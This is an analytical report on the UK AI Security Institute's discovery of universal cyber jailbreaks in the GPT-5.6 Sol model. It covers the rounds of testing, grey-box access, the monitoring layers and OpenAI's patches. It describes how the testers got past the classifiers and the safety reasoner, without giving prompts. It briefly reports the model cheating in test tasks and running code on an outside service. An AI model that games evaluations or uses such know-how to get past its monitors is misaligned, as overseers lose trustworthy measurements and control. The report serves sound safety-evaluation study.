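# What followed the UK AI Security Institute's discovery of universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol

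## The model, the testers and the order of events

GPT-5.6 Sol is a large language model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July 2026. The same day, it disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing up to then. These are attacks that get the model to provide many kinds of prohibited hacking help without a new technique for each.

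For the two weeks before the disclosure, only selected partners could use the model, because the US government had asked OpenAI to delay the general launch. Two weeks before that, the same government had ordered a rival developer, Anthropic, to block foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a jailbreak. The dates rule out some causal links between these events.

### Three models and a risk rating

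OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a family of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a capable lower-cost option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The number refers to the generation and the name to the tier, according to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company's announcement of 26 June. In August OpenAI released newer versions of Sol and Luna with the same safeguards. The jailbreaks disclosed in July concern the earlier version of Sol.

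OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that covers risks of severe harm. In cybersecurity, the relevant levels are High and, above it, Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A Critical model could, without human intervention, develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or it could plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna High, not Critical.

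In OpenAI's own tests, Sol scored 96.7% on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string. In a harder test, it spent days looking for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including web browsers. It found credible flaws and in some cases built components of an attack, but it never produced a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI took that as evidence against a Critical rating. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, a commentary from the preview period, had no doubt about the High rating and guessed that Sol was roughly a third of the way from its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to Anthropic's Mythos 5.

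A rating of this kind measures ability. How easily a stranger can get at that ability depends on the safeguards.

### Jailbreaks, red-teaming and system cards

The safeguards against misuse in GPT-5.6 include refusals trained into the model, automated monitors that can block its output, action against suspicious accounts, and limits on who gets the most sensitive help. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks vary considerably in difficulty. In one part of the card, OpenAI tests jailbreaks against the model alone, with the production monitors switched off, and Sol resisted them about as well as GPT-5.5. An attacker using the finished product must also get past the monitors.

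A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI treats this kind as the main danger in cybersecurity because serious help with hacking comes from agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools and works through many steps with little human direction. OpenAI says such a task takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If every turn needed its own jailbreak, the quality of the work would fall and the attacker would need far more effort, whereas a universal jailbreak only has to be developed once.

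OpenAI also concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make them slow and laborious to find. By that standard, the time and skill needed to find a jailbreak are much more informative than the fact that one exists. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's experts had already found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, which drew out prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

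People look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with its owner's agreement, to find its weaknesses. Human experts do some of this work, and the rest is automated search, for which OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on GPT-5.6. Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards, and UK AISI did so separately. These outside testers had grey-box access, which means they could see some of the system's internals that ordinary users and real attackers cannot, such as the labels that the monitoring classifiers assigned. That makes their job easier than an attacker's and complicates any estimate of how quickly a criminal would get the same result.

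The results appear in a system card, the document in which OpenAI reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The main public account of UK AISI's finding is therefore a summary by the company whose product failed the test, though the summary is unflattering. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter as a public summary of a longer internal report, without details that could help attackers.

### The British and American testers

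Besides attacking GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, UK AISI measured the model's hacking ability, looked for signs that it would sabotage AI safety research, and checked how well a monitor could catch bad behaviour from the model's written reasoning.

The ability tests give some idea of what a jailbreak might expose. Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. UK AISI concluded that Sol can attack at least small business networks with weak security, if it already has some access to them and someone directs it to attack. The institute added that its test networks are smaller and simpler than real ones. But Irregular, a private security lab that also tested Sol for OpenAI, judged its offensive ability similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger. Both assessments may be right, since they relied on different tests.

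The American counterpart of UK AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, which also tests advanced AI models. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. The law firm Steptoe reports that "Commerce's own AI lab" tested the new safety filter added for Fable 5's return, a description that fits CAISI. The cybersecurity and safeguards chapters of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card mention UK AISI repeatedly but never mention CAISI. The US government requested the limit on the preview, but the published jailbreak finding came from UK AISI.

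### Timeline

All dates are in 2026.

- 2 June: The White House issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity.
- 3 June: Four private red-teaming organisations got access to GPT-5.6, by OpenAI's account.
- 12 June: The US government issued its export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Fable 5's launch, as The Next Web reported.
- 26 June: OpenAI opened the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and published a first system card.
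- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifted the order on Fable 5, according to Steptoe, and the model returned worldwide the next day.
- 7 July: News came out that a public release of GPT-5.6 was near.
- 9 July: OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public and published the full system card, with UK AISI's finding in it.
- 10 July: *Fortune* reported on the finding.

The entry for 3 June concerns only the private organisations. OpenAI gives no date for the start of UK AISI's testing or for any of its rounds.

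The public learned of the jailbreaks on 9 July, the day the preview ended, so outsiders never knew about them while the model was still restricted. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, a newsletter from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, covers the launch and the jailbreaks together, as most readers would have encountered them.

### Did the first system card mention the jailbreaks?

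OpenAI had not yet disclosed the finding on 26 June, as that reading of the timeline requires. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) does not mention UK AISI.

A reader of the preview card during those two weeks would have been fairly reassured about universal jailbreaks. OpenAI reported that, early in the campaign, the best attack from its automated search let the model complete 10% of the tasks on a benchmark of hacking problems with the safeguards running. After OpenAI added further protections, the figure dropped to zero. On outside attacks, OpenAI said only that external testers had looked for gaps and that testing would continue during the preview. The card also gave results from four outside groups, with SecureBio testing biology, Irregular hacking ability, METR how far the model could automate AI research, and Apollo Research deception. None of these results concerned attempts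 to break the safeguards. thezvi's walkthrough of the preview card also names Irregular and SecureBio as outside testers but does not mention UK AISI.

The card of 9 July has two new passages between those on the automated search and the measures against accounts. One covers the four private organisations, whose findings OpenAI says it mitigated before launch. The other reports UK AISI's jailbreaks. The PDF that OpenAI dated 9 July already includes the UK AISI passage, so it was there from the start and the timeline needs no correction. OpenAI added to the card on 3 August, but that addition concerns a different kind of attack.

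It is unclear why the finding was missing from the first card. UK AISI may have found the jailbreaks only after 26 June, or it may have found some of them earlier and OpenAI may have left them out of a document it had promised to update at general release. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the discovery came during "pre-deployment testing", but that could mean before 26 June or before 9 July, because OpenAI described the limited preview itself as an initial deployment.

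The private organisations had been at work for more than three weeks by 26 June, yet the preview card does not include their results either. The absence of UK AISI's results is therefore poor evidence that the institute had not started. But the card omits all of UK AISI's work, including results that reflect well on the model, such as the finding of no confirmed cases of unprompted sabotage of safety research. OpenAI could have published those results if it had wanted to hide only the bad news. A simpler explanation is that the institute's results were not ready for publication, or that OpenAI was saving them for the full card, but nothing OpenAI has published confirms this.

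The June and July cards both refer to the internal safeguards report, which informed the recommendation of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI concluded from the report in June that the safeguards were sufficient for the preview period, and in July that they were sufficient for general availability. The July passage on UK AISI is in a chapter that OpenAI describes as a summary of that report, so by OpenAI's own description the company knew about the jailbreak finding when it decided to make the model generally available.

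### What the dates leave open

The directive on Fable 5, the limited preview and the end of the Fable 5 controls all came before the finding was published, so its publication cannot have caused them. News of the coming public release also came out two days before the finding was published. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the White House request behind the preview to cybersecurity concerns like those that led to the controls on Anthropic.

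UK AISI and OpenAI knew about the jailbreaks before anyone else, and OpenAI was changing its system in response while the public knew nothing. The finding could have affected the safeguards before it was published, and the July card confirms that it did. In principle it could also have affected decisions about access, but that depends on whether American officials heard of the jailbreaks before 9 July. OpenAI did not address that question in either card or in its announcement of the preview.

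## What the UK AI Security Institute found

OpenAI describes UK AISI's jailbreaks in one seven-sentence paragraph. Some of its claims are much firmer than others. The claim about speed is the easiest to misread, because UK AISI's testers had information that no outside attacker would have.

### Universal jailbreaks in every round

UK AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds. The institute attacked the safeguards and reported the jailbreaks it found, OpenAI changed the system in response, and the institute attacked again. The institute succeeded in every round up to 9 July.

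The repeated successes are more informative than any single one because the testers returned each time to a system that OpenAI had already changed. Each round after the first was therefore also a rough test of the previous fixes, and the testers got past the safeguards in every round. OpenAI does not say whether the later jailbreaks were new or variations on old ones that had survived the fixes.

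The finding concerns only hacking. OpenAI reports no UK AISI findings on the safeguards against biological misuse and does not say whether the institute tested them.

Some of the jailbreaks let the model complete long agentic tasks in areas such as vulnerability discovery (finding flaws in software) and exploit development (turning a flaw into a working attack). OpenAI specifically tries to prevent ordinary users from getting this kind of help, so the jailbreaks worked in an area it had chosen to defend. Its monitors are supposed to block large-scale autonomous vulnerability research and the development of exploits that chain several flaws together, except for users in Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives verified security workers more help than other users can get.

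OpenAI says the jailbreaks "included" ones that worked on long tasks, so others may not have. A jailbreak that produces a prohibited answer in a short exchange can still fail over dozens of turns, because the monitors have many more chances to catch it. For the four private red-teaming organisations, OpenAI first required an attack to draw out prohibited output on multiple examples, then assessed it on longer tests. OpenAI does not say what standard UK AISI used.

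A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards can still be of little use if it makes the model worse at the task. UK AISI's jailbreaks appeared to leave Sol's ability intact on public benchmarks of offensive hacking. OpenAI gives no scores for them, only for the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of a set of hacking problems under that jailbreak and 83.6% without it. That was a different attack, but it shows that a universal jailbreak can leave a model's performance almost unchanged.

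UK AISI also expected further red-teaming to turn up similar jailbreaks, even after OpenAI had worked on the ones UK AISI reported. Stanislav Fort, founder of the AI security company AISLE, took the same view. He told *Fortune* that patching is necessary but closes only "those specific attack instances, not the category as a whole" (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI did not really dispute this. When *Fortune* asked about the finding, the company pointed to its launch announcement, in which it accepted that people would discover new jailbreaks and promised to fix them quickly.

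### What grey-box access does to "hours"

According to OpenAI, UK AISI often developed its jailbreaks within hours. To interpret that figure, it helps to know what the testers could see.

OpenAI's monitoring has two main stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on hacking or biology. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, determines whether the response falls into a prohibited category and blocks it if the risk is high. Sol also has classifiers that monitor its internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer for a check. Ordinary users see little of this, so when an answer fails to arrive, they have to guess which part of the system stopped it and why.

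OpenAI gave UK AISI the classifiers' labels in real time, the safety reasoner's chain of thought (the written reasoning that leads to a decision), and the exact wording of the policy. The testers could immediately see whether an attempt had set off a classifier, read why the monitor had flagged it, and check what help the policy permitted and prohibited.

The private testers also saw the monitor's reasoning and labels, which OpenAI says let them probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have. OpenAI mentions the exact policy wording only in connection with UK AISI.

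"Hours" is therefore the time it took expert testers with unusual help, and it is a poor estimate of a criminal's effort. Kahn also notes that the privileged access probably shortened the work and that a normal user could not easily repeat it. But the same article reports that the agency called the jailbreaks "relatively easy to discover". That goes further than OpenAI's summary, which gives a rough time and the test conditions but no judgement from UK AISI about how hard the work was.

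Neither OpenAI nor UK AISI has published a direct test of how much longer an equally skilled outside team would need to jailbreak the same safeguards through an ordinary account. As a hypothetical example, suppose a jailbreak took UK AISI five hours. If grey-box access made the work ten times faster, the outside team would need about fifty hours, a little over a working week for one person, which a small criminal group could easily manage. If it made the work a hundred times faster, the team would need five hundred hours, or about three months for one person. That would deter most casual attackers, though probably not a well-funded group.

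Besides lacking information, an outsider who makes hundreds of suspicious attempts may lose their account before finding a working jailbreak. OpenAI escalates accounts that cross its risk thresholds for closer review, and it can restrict or ban them.

Other considerations favour the attacker. The inside information helps with finding a jailbreak, but a finished jailbreak is only an input, so people can use it without seeing the monitors. One skilled person can spend the time to find a jailbreak and then share it with many others. Attackers can also keep searching for as long as the product is on sale, whereas UK AISI had to work before the launch.

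UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every version it tested, but its result does not settle whether they were as hard for ordinary attackers to find as OpenAI intended. The finding also makes OpenAI's automated testing less reassuring. In that testing, the success rate of the best attack fell to zero after fixes, but this result applied only to that one attack.

### What OpenAI and UK AISI did not publish

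The finding would be easier to weigh with a few basic numbers. OpenAI left out:

- The number of rounds. OpenAI mentions "several", and a failure in all of three rounds would be weaker evidence than a failure in all of ten.
- The hours per jailbreak. "Often" within hours leaves room for some that took much longer. OpenAI also does not say whether these were the hours of one person, a team or a computer. The last is possible, since UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks in February 2026, though nothing published connects it to the tests of Sol.
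- Success rates. There is no figure for the share of prohibited requests that a jailbreak unlocked, or for how reliably it worked on any one of them.
- The benchmark scores behind the claim that the jailbreaks preserved the model's capabilities.
- Whether UK AISI tested the exact version of the safeguards that went on public release.

When OpenAI added material to the card on 3 August, it left the paragraph on UK AISI unchanged.

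UK AISI does not appear to have filled these gaps itself. As of 25 November 2026, neither its blog nor its separate list of red-teaming research included a report on Sol's safeguards. A paper published elsewhere could be missing from both, but the institute has reported on other OpenAI models there. It published a post on GPT-5.5's hacking ability in the spring and another in September on how a later model, GPT-6 Astra, behaved in simulated attacks.

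Withholding some of these details makes sense, because a detailed account of a working jailbreak would help people copy it. But attackers would gain very little from knowing the number of rounds or the typical number of hours, while everyone else could learn quite a lot.

### What a working jailbreak would unlock

How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model can do once its safeguards are bypassed. UK AISI measured those capabilities separately, and OpenAI published the results in more detail than the jailbreak finding.

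| UK AISI test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level capture-the-flag tasks | 95.0% ± 9.8% | 85.0% ± 11.6% |
| "The Last Ones": completed all 32 steps | 7 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| "Doing Life": reached step 21 of 23 | 3 of 10 attempts | 1 of 10 attempts |

"The Last Ones" and "Doing Life" are cyber ranges, simulated networks that experts build with deliberate weaknesses. The Last Ones imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 post, estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack itself.

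Sol never completed Doing Life. This range has some extra protection, including antivirus software on every machine, and its designers have disabled older network protocols. OpenAI says the two ranges are still similar in overall difficulty, so Sol's record on The Last Ones does not carry over to every network of that kind.

Sol beat GPT-5.5 on all three tests, but the samples are small. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least as wide as 7 completions against 2 would occur in about 7% of such comparisons, by Fisher's exact test. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports 3 completions in 10 for GPT-5.5 on the same range, one more than OpenAI's card does. Neither source explains the difference. Using 3 instead of 2 raises the 7% to about 18%. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the margins of error overlap. Sol is probably better at hacking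 than GPT-5.5, but these results don't establish by how much.

OpenAI reports that Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in UK AISI's agentic cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. In one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. OpenAI does not explain how UK AISI scored the attempts that involved cheating, which makes the scores a little harder to interpret.

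The ranges are also easier than real targets. According to CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, a model is not penalized for actions that would trigger an alert, and the designers have made sure that a path to the end exists. Completing the range shows that a model can sustain a long attack, but not that the model could do so unnoticed or break into the network in the first place.

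In another respect, the ranges may understate what models can do, because testers cap the amount of text a model can process in each attempt. UK AISI found that performance would probably keep improving beyond the cap, so an attacker willing to pay for longer runs might exceed the published scores.

Nobody has published a test in which Sol attacked The Last Ones with its safeguards running and one of UK AISI's jailbreaks in place. The inference that a jailbroken Sol could complete the range 7 times in 10 therefore relies on OpenAI's statement that the jailbreaks supported long agentic tasks and appeared to preserve capability on public benchmarks. This inference is reasonable, but the ranges are longer and less familiar than public benchmarks, and the monitors would have many chances to interrupt the attack.

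Moderately skilled attackers probably have more to gain from such a jailbreak than the most capable ones. OpenAI worries about some catastrophic attacks, such as an intrusion into industrial control systems or a multi-billion-dollar bank theft, but it argues that Sol's improvements do not necessarily remove the obstacles to them. It also wants to stop moderately skilled individuals and small groups from attacking many poorly defended targets, which resemble the small, weakly secured networks that UK AISI judged Sol able to attack.

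Such an attacker could also avoid jailbreaks by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Safeguards barely hindered UK AISI when it tested recent open-weight models. But these models were much weaker. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model most capable at hacking as of June 2026, reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average, according to CAISI. Kimi K3, released a week after Sol and due to become open-weight later that month, reached step 17 on average and completed one attempt in ten, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

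UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In July 2026, a jailbreak of Sol therefore gave an attacker hacking ability that open-weight models could not, though that advantage may not last long.

Margaret Cunningham, of the cybersecurity company Darktrace, similarly told Kahn that people should treat the jailbreaks as neither catastrophic nor irrelevant. She was less concerned about one jailbroken model than about the faster discovery of flaws in general, while defenders still rely on people to work out which ones matter and which they can patch.

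### The earlier test of GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, describes UK AISI's earlier universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 more precisely than the later card describes those of Sol. The institute's experts took six hours to develop the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, which also worked in multi-turn agentic settings.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not confirm that the final version worked. The version OpenAI provided for the check had a configuration fault. OpenAI reported that its final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from a separate set of external red-teaming campaigns.

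The work took hours in both April and July, but the published times don't show whether the safeguards improved much between the two tests. OpenAI does not describe what UK AISI could see during the GPT-5.5 test, and it calls the access it gave the private testers of GPT-5.6 "unprecedented". If UK AISI could also see more of the system the second time, it could have broken stronger safeguards in about the same number of hours.

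UK AISI tested Sol more thoroughly than GPT-5.5 in one respect. It could attack successive versions of Sol and report what still failed, while the configuration fault had kept it from checking OpenAI's final repairs to GPT-5.5. OpenAI launched Sol without reporting any confirmation from UK AISI that the last round of fixes had worked. It said only that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported.

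## How OpenAI changed the safeguards

The only safeguard changes OpenAI links to UK AISI are fixes for the specific jailbreaks the institute reported. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate those attacks by the launch, but it does not say how many fixes it made or which parts of the system it altered. The day after the launch, Kahn noted that it was unclear how robust the fixes were.

OpenAI has published much more about the rest of the safeguards, including several measurements. It published most of this before the finding was disclosed, and none of the measurements covers UK AISI's attacks.

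### What happens to a reported jailbreak

In its June announcement, OpenAI described a rapid-response process for new jailbreaks. Staff reproduce the attack, assess how serious it is, decide how urgently to deal with it, and fix the weakness it exploits. They then add the attack to OpenAI's regular tests to check for similar failures later. They reproduce the attack first because engineers need to rerun it to tell whether a fix has worked.

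UK AISI and OpenAI had already worked in a similar way for more than a year before the Sol jailbreaks. In 2025, the institute attacked prototype safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tried again. In September of that year, OpenAI wrote that the two teams had met roughly once a week from May, through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

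OpenAI says it mitigated "all findings" from the private red-teaming organisations, but only that it "worked to" mitigate UK AISI's jailbreaks. At the start of the card, it promises to reproduce, mitigate and retest reported attacks, but it does not mention retesting in the paragraph on UK AISI. The wording may just be loose, but taken literally it leaves open the possibility that some of UK AISI's jailbreaks still worked, at least in part, at launch.

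### The path of a request through the defences

OpenAI's policy prohibits ordinary users from having Sol search a company's live servers for flaws and chain them into an attack. It also prohibits developing advanced malware and releasing it indiscriminately. The policy allows a lot of related work, such as teaching security, debugging, and helping a person look for vulnerabilities in code. The safeguards have to distinguish prohibited requests from allowed ones, often when the technical content is nearly the same.

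OpenAI trained Sol to refuse prohibited requests, including ones in which users disguise their intent. In August, OpenAI reported that Sol scored 98.1% on a refusal test that used production data, compared with 92.8% for GPT-5.5. On synthetic data, the scores were 99.8% and 97.5%. The training seems to have made refusals more reliable, but in OpenAI's separate test of elaborate jailbreaks, Sol on its own did only about as well as GPT-5.5.

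If Sol starts to comply with a harmful request, the activation classifiers may interrupt it. They monitor activations, the internal numbers a language model computes as it produces text, for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. When they detect one, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, and the answer then either resumes or ends. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ. Sol and Terra have them, but Luna does not, and OpenAI uses the pausing system only for higher-risk cases.

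A broader check covers every conversation on all three models. It starts with fast topical classifiers that flag anything about hacking or biology. For Sol, some of these classifiers read activations, and others are updated versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classifiers. If any classifier flags content, that content goes to the next stage.

The safety reasoner then blocks high-risk responses. For users outside Trusted Access for Cyber, these include some dual-use work that the model's own training might let through. OpenAI argues that many other systems rely on classifier flags alone, so less intelligent models decide what to block. A model that can reason about the whole conversation should be better at telling a defender from an attacker.

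OpenAI can also act against a user's account after an automated review and sometimes a human one. Repeated attempts to chain exploits count against the user even if they all fail. Short of a ban, OpenAI may monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests or cut off its access to advanced hacking help. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can assign each of their users an identifier, so that OpenAI can act against one user without blocking the whole company.

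These defences partly depend on one another. The activation and topical classifiers both pass suspicious content to the safety reasoner, so a response that a classifier flagged can still reach the user if the reasoner wrongly clears it. Account reviews also rely on the monitoring systems, so an attack that the monitors don't recognise leaves reviewers less evidence. OpenAI says that in biology it trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that their failures are less correlated, but it doesn't say this about cybersecurity.

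### What was already in place in June

OpenAI had already described the activation classifiers, which were new with GPT-5.6, in the preview card of 26 June, along with the topical classifiers, the safety reasoner and the measures against accounts. It described them all in the same words in July. None of these safeguards can therefore be a response to the disclosure of UK AISI's jailbreaks on 9 July, and OpenAI does not credit the institute with any of them. The institute's earlier jailbreak of GPT-5.5 may have influenced the design, but OpenAI has not said so.

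The system may have changed between the two cards even though its description did not. Engineers could have retrained a classifier, lowered a threshold or rewritten the policy that the safety reasoner applies. The fixes for UK AISI's jailbreaks were probably changes of this kind. OpenAI says it can quickly update the protections that rely on reasoning, without retraining classifiers from scratch, which would suit repeated rounds of testing with new attacks.

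Both cards report the monitoring system's recall, the share of high-risk examples it flags, and these figures do suggest that something changed.

| Recall on OpenAI's test set | Card of 26 June | Card of 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Cybersecurity, prompts | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Cybersecurity, generated responses | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Biology, overall | 94.8% | 94.8% |
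| Biology, prompts | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Biology, generated responses | 89.7% | 89.7% |

All three cybersecurity figures changed, while the biology figures stayed the same. Either OpenAI adjusted the cybersecurity monitoring during the preview, or it changed or reran the test. An adjustment would fit UK AISI's finding, which concerned only hacking. But the private organisations were also testing the cybersecurity safeguards in those weeks, so the figures don't show whose attacks prompted any adjustment.

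Recall rose by 3.3 percentage points on prompts and fell slightly on the other two measures. OpenAI does not give the number of examples, so these changes may be too small to mean much, and they don't show that detection improved. Even a very effective fix for one particular jailbreak could leave these averages almost unchanged.

### Why universal jailbreaks come first

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why OpenAI prioritizes universal jailbreaks. Suppose an attack takes 100 turns and each turn needs a fresh jailbreak that works 90% of the time. The chance that all 100 work is 0.9^100, or about 0.003% (roughly 1 in 38,000). But if a jailbreak that works on the first turn carries over to all the others, the attacker's chance of finishing stays near 90% however long the task is.

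This assumes that a single failure ruins the attempt. If the attacker can retry a failed turn, the task takes about 111 tries on average, which is hardly any protection. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the average rises to about 376,000 tries. OpenAI says that needing a new jailbreak each turn makes the attacker's effort grow exponentially, but that is true only when failures force a restart. The argument therefore depends partly on the measures against accounts, which penalize failed attempts.

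The blogger thezvi accepted the general argument but worried about jailbreaks that are broad without being fully universal, and about single turns that might last for hours or days. If the attack in the toy example had only ten long turns, an attacker using a separate jailbreak for each would get through all of them about 35% of the time. thezvi added that the argument holds only if attackers cannot automate finding a new jailbreak for each turn.

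UK AISI's jailbreaks were universal, and some kept working through long agentic tasks, so its results did not depend on any of these intermediate cases.

### Automated red-teaming

OpenAI's automated red-teaming used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years of continuous running. The red-teaming used several methods, including optimisation, which improves an attack step by step, and reinforcement learning, which rewards an automated attacker for succeeding.

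To measure how dangerous a jailbreak was, OpenAI tested it on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking problems. Sol had to work through hundreds of tool calls with the jailbreak in place, and OpenAI counted the problems Sol solved. To score well, a jailbreak had to work across many different tasks without making the model much worse at them.

OpenAI reported these results for the best universal jailbreak from its search:

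| Conditions | CyberGym success rate |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, against the first defences | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The first defences therefore prevented about 88% of the successes that the jailbreak would otherwise have allowed, and the later fixes prevented the rest. The comparison with blocking switched off shows that the monitors were responsible and that the model's own refusals did almost nothing to stop this attack.

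The final figure of zero is much less informative than the others, because OpenAI tested its fixes on the same attack it had used to develop them. Testing the finished defences on jailbreaks the engineers had never used would have been more convincing. OpenAI also does not say how many other universal jailbreaks its search found, or how well they worked after the fixes.

If UK AISI ran any of its rounds after 26 June, when OpenAI first published these figures, its testers broke a system that had already passed this test. This would not be very surprising. OpenAI describes its automated search as black-box, which usually means an attacker sees only a system's inputs and outputs. UK AISI's testers had grey-box access, and people who can see why an attempt failed may find jailbreaks that a much larger black-box search misses.

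OpenAI has published no comparable figures for UK AISI's jailbreaks, so the drop from 10% to 0% can't be attributed to fixing them.

### The private red-teaming organisations

OpenAI had the four private organisations attack the safeguards for more than a month, through a special connection that behaved like the finished product. The organisations used human experts and automated methods. Many of the testers had worked on earlier launches, so they knew OpenAI's policies and could build on old attacks.

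OpenAI changed its policies and system-level safeguards as the findings came in. It prioritized attacks that still worked on longer tests, including CyberGym and ExploitBench, which tests whether the model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI followed a similar process with UK AISI, so the effects of the two campaigns are hard to separate. An improvement in the safeguards between early June and 9 July could have come from either campaign, from the automated search, or from OpenAI's own staff.

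OpenAI does not report how many jailbreaks the private organisations found, how long they took, or whether any organisation tried again after the last fixes. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found, but that statement, like the zero on CyberGym, covers only attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

### How much the monitors catch

At launch, the monitoring system flagged 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity examples in OpenAI's test. The blogger thezvi, looking at the slightly higher figure in the preview card, called the monitor "far from perfect". But he thought that catching 81% of what gets past the model's refusals would be a good next step, especially if users do not get unlimited attempts.

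OpenAI made the test deliberately hard, building it from borderline cases in production traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet seen in use. The monitors would probably catch more than 80.6% of obvious misuse, but they might catch far less from a skilled attacker who keeps changing an attack until it gets through. OpenAI does not say how many of the examples, if any, contained jailbreaks.

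Recall is also not enough to judge the monitors by, because a system that flagged every conversation would have a recall of 100% and be useless. Neither card gives the share of harmless conversations that the monitors block, which is needed as well.

In July, OpenAI said that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. This is probably because OpenAI now blocks a wider range of activity, including borderline requests that it used to allow, or sends many more conversations to the reasoner. If the new safeguards caught ten times as much of the same activity, the old ones could have caught at most a tenth of it. That would be a poor record, and it fits badly with OpenAI's statement that its reasoning monitor performs about as well as GPT-5.5's did in offline tests.

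OpenAI's description supports this reading. The company called the approach "more conservative" and warned that it could get in the way of legitimate users. Much of the activity blocked as "potentially" harmful may have been harmless. The tenfold increase is good evidence that the safeguards became stricter, but not that they became ten times better at stopping attackers.

If UK AISI's work had a wider effect, it was most likely this stricter approach. In June, OpenAI had said that feedback from the preview would help it reduce unnecessary blocks before the wider release. Two weeks later it was emphasising caution and said it was still strengthening the system against "adaptive attacks", which change in response to the defences. UK AISI had been carrying out attacks of this kind.

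The connection is still a guess. OpenAI did not mention the institute when it explained the new approach, and the private testers' attacks were adaptive too. The tenfold comparison is with earlier models, so Sol's safeguards may have been equally strict in June, before OpenAI published the figure.

### Can patches keep up with new jailbreaks?

Stanislav Fort objected that a patch blocks one attack but not others in the same category. His objection applies to the only change that OpenAI links to UK AISI. In June, before anyone raised this objection, OpenAI itself wrote that a safeguard that works only against a fixed set of known attacks is not robust enough for a frontier model.

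OpenAI says the patches are only one part of the defence. In the launch announcement, it also cited layers of safeguards that can still work when one fails, continuous monitoring, a process for fixing new jailbreaks quickly, and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses. It called the fixing process new, but it had described a very similar one two weeks earlier, so this change also came before the finding was public.

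The case for layered safeguards is strongest when the layers fail independently. In OpenAI's two tests, refusals failed 1.9% of the time and the monitors missed 19.4% of what they should have caught. If these failures were unrelated, only about 0.4% of prohibited requests would get through both. But the two tests used different examples, and a successful jailbreak makes the refusals and the monitors fail together. UK AISI's testers found such jailbreaks in every round, so multiplying the two rates would greatly underestimate the risk from a skilled attacker.

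OpenAI does not say whether UK AISI's testers risked losing their accounts, or whether a reviewer would have noticed the pattern of their requests. A criminal would face that risk both while searching for a jailbreak and while using it. The finding is therefore least informative about the measures against accounts, the one layer of safeguards for which OpenAI has published no results.

OpenAI can respond quickly only to attacks it knows about. UK AISI reported its jailbreaks, but a criminal would keep one secret for as long as it was useful. OpenAI would then have to detect it with monitors the jailbreak was designed to get past, notice suspicious behaviour on the account, or receive a report from someone else who found the same attack.

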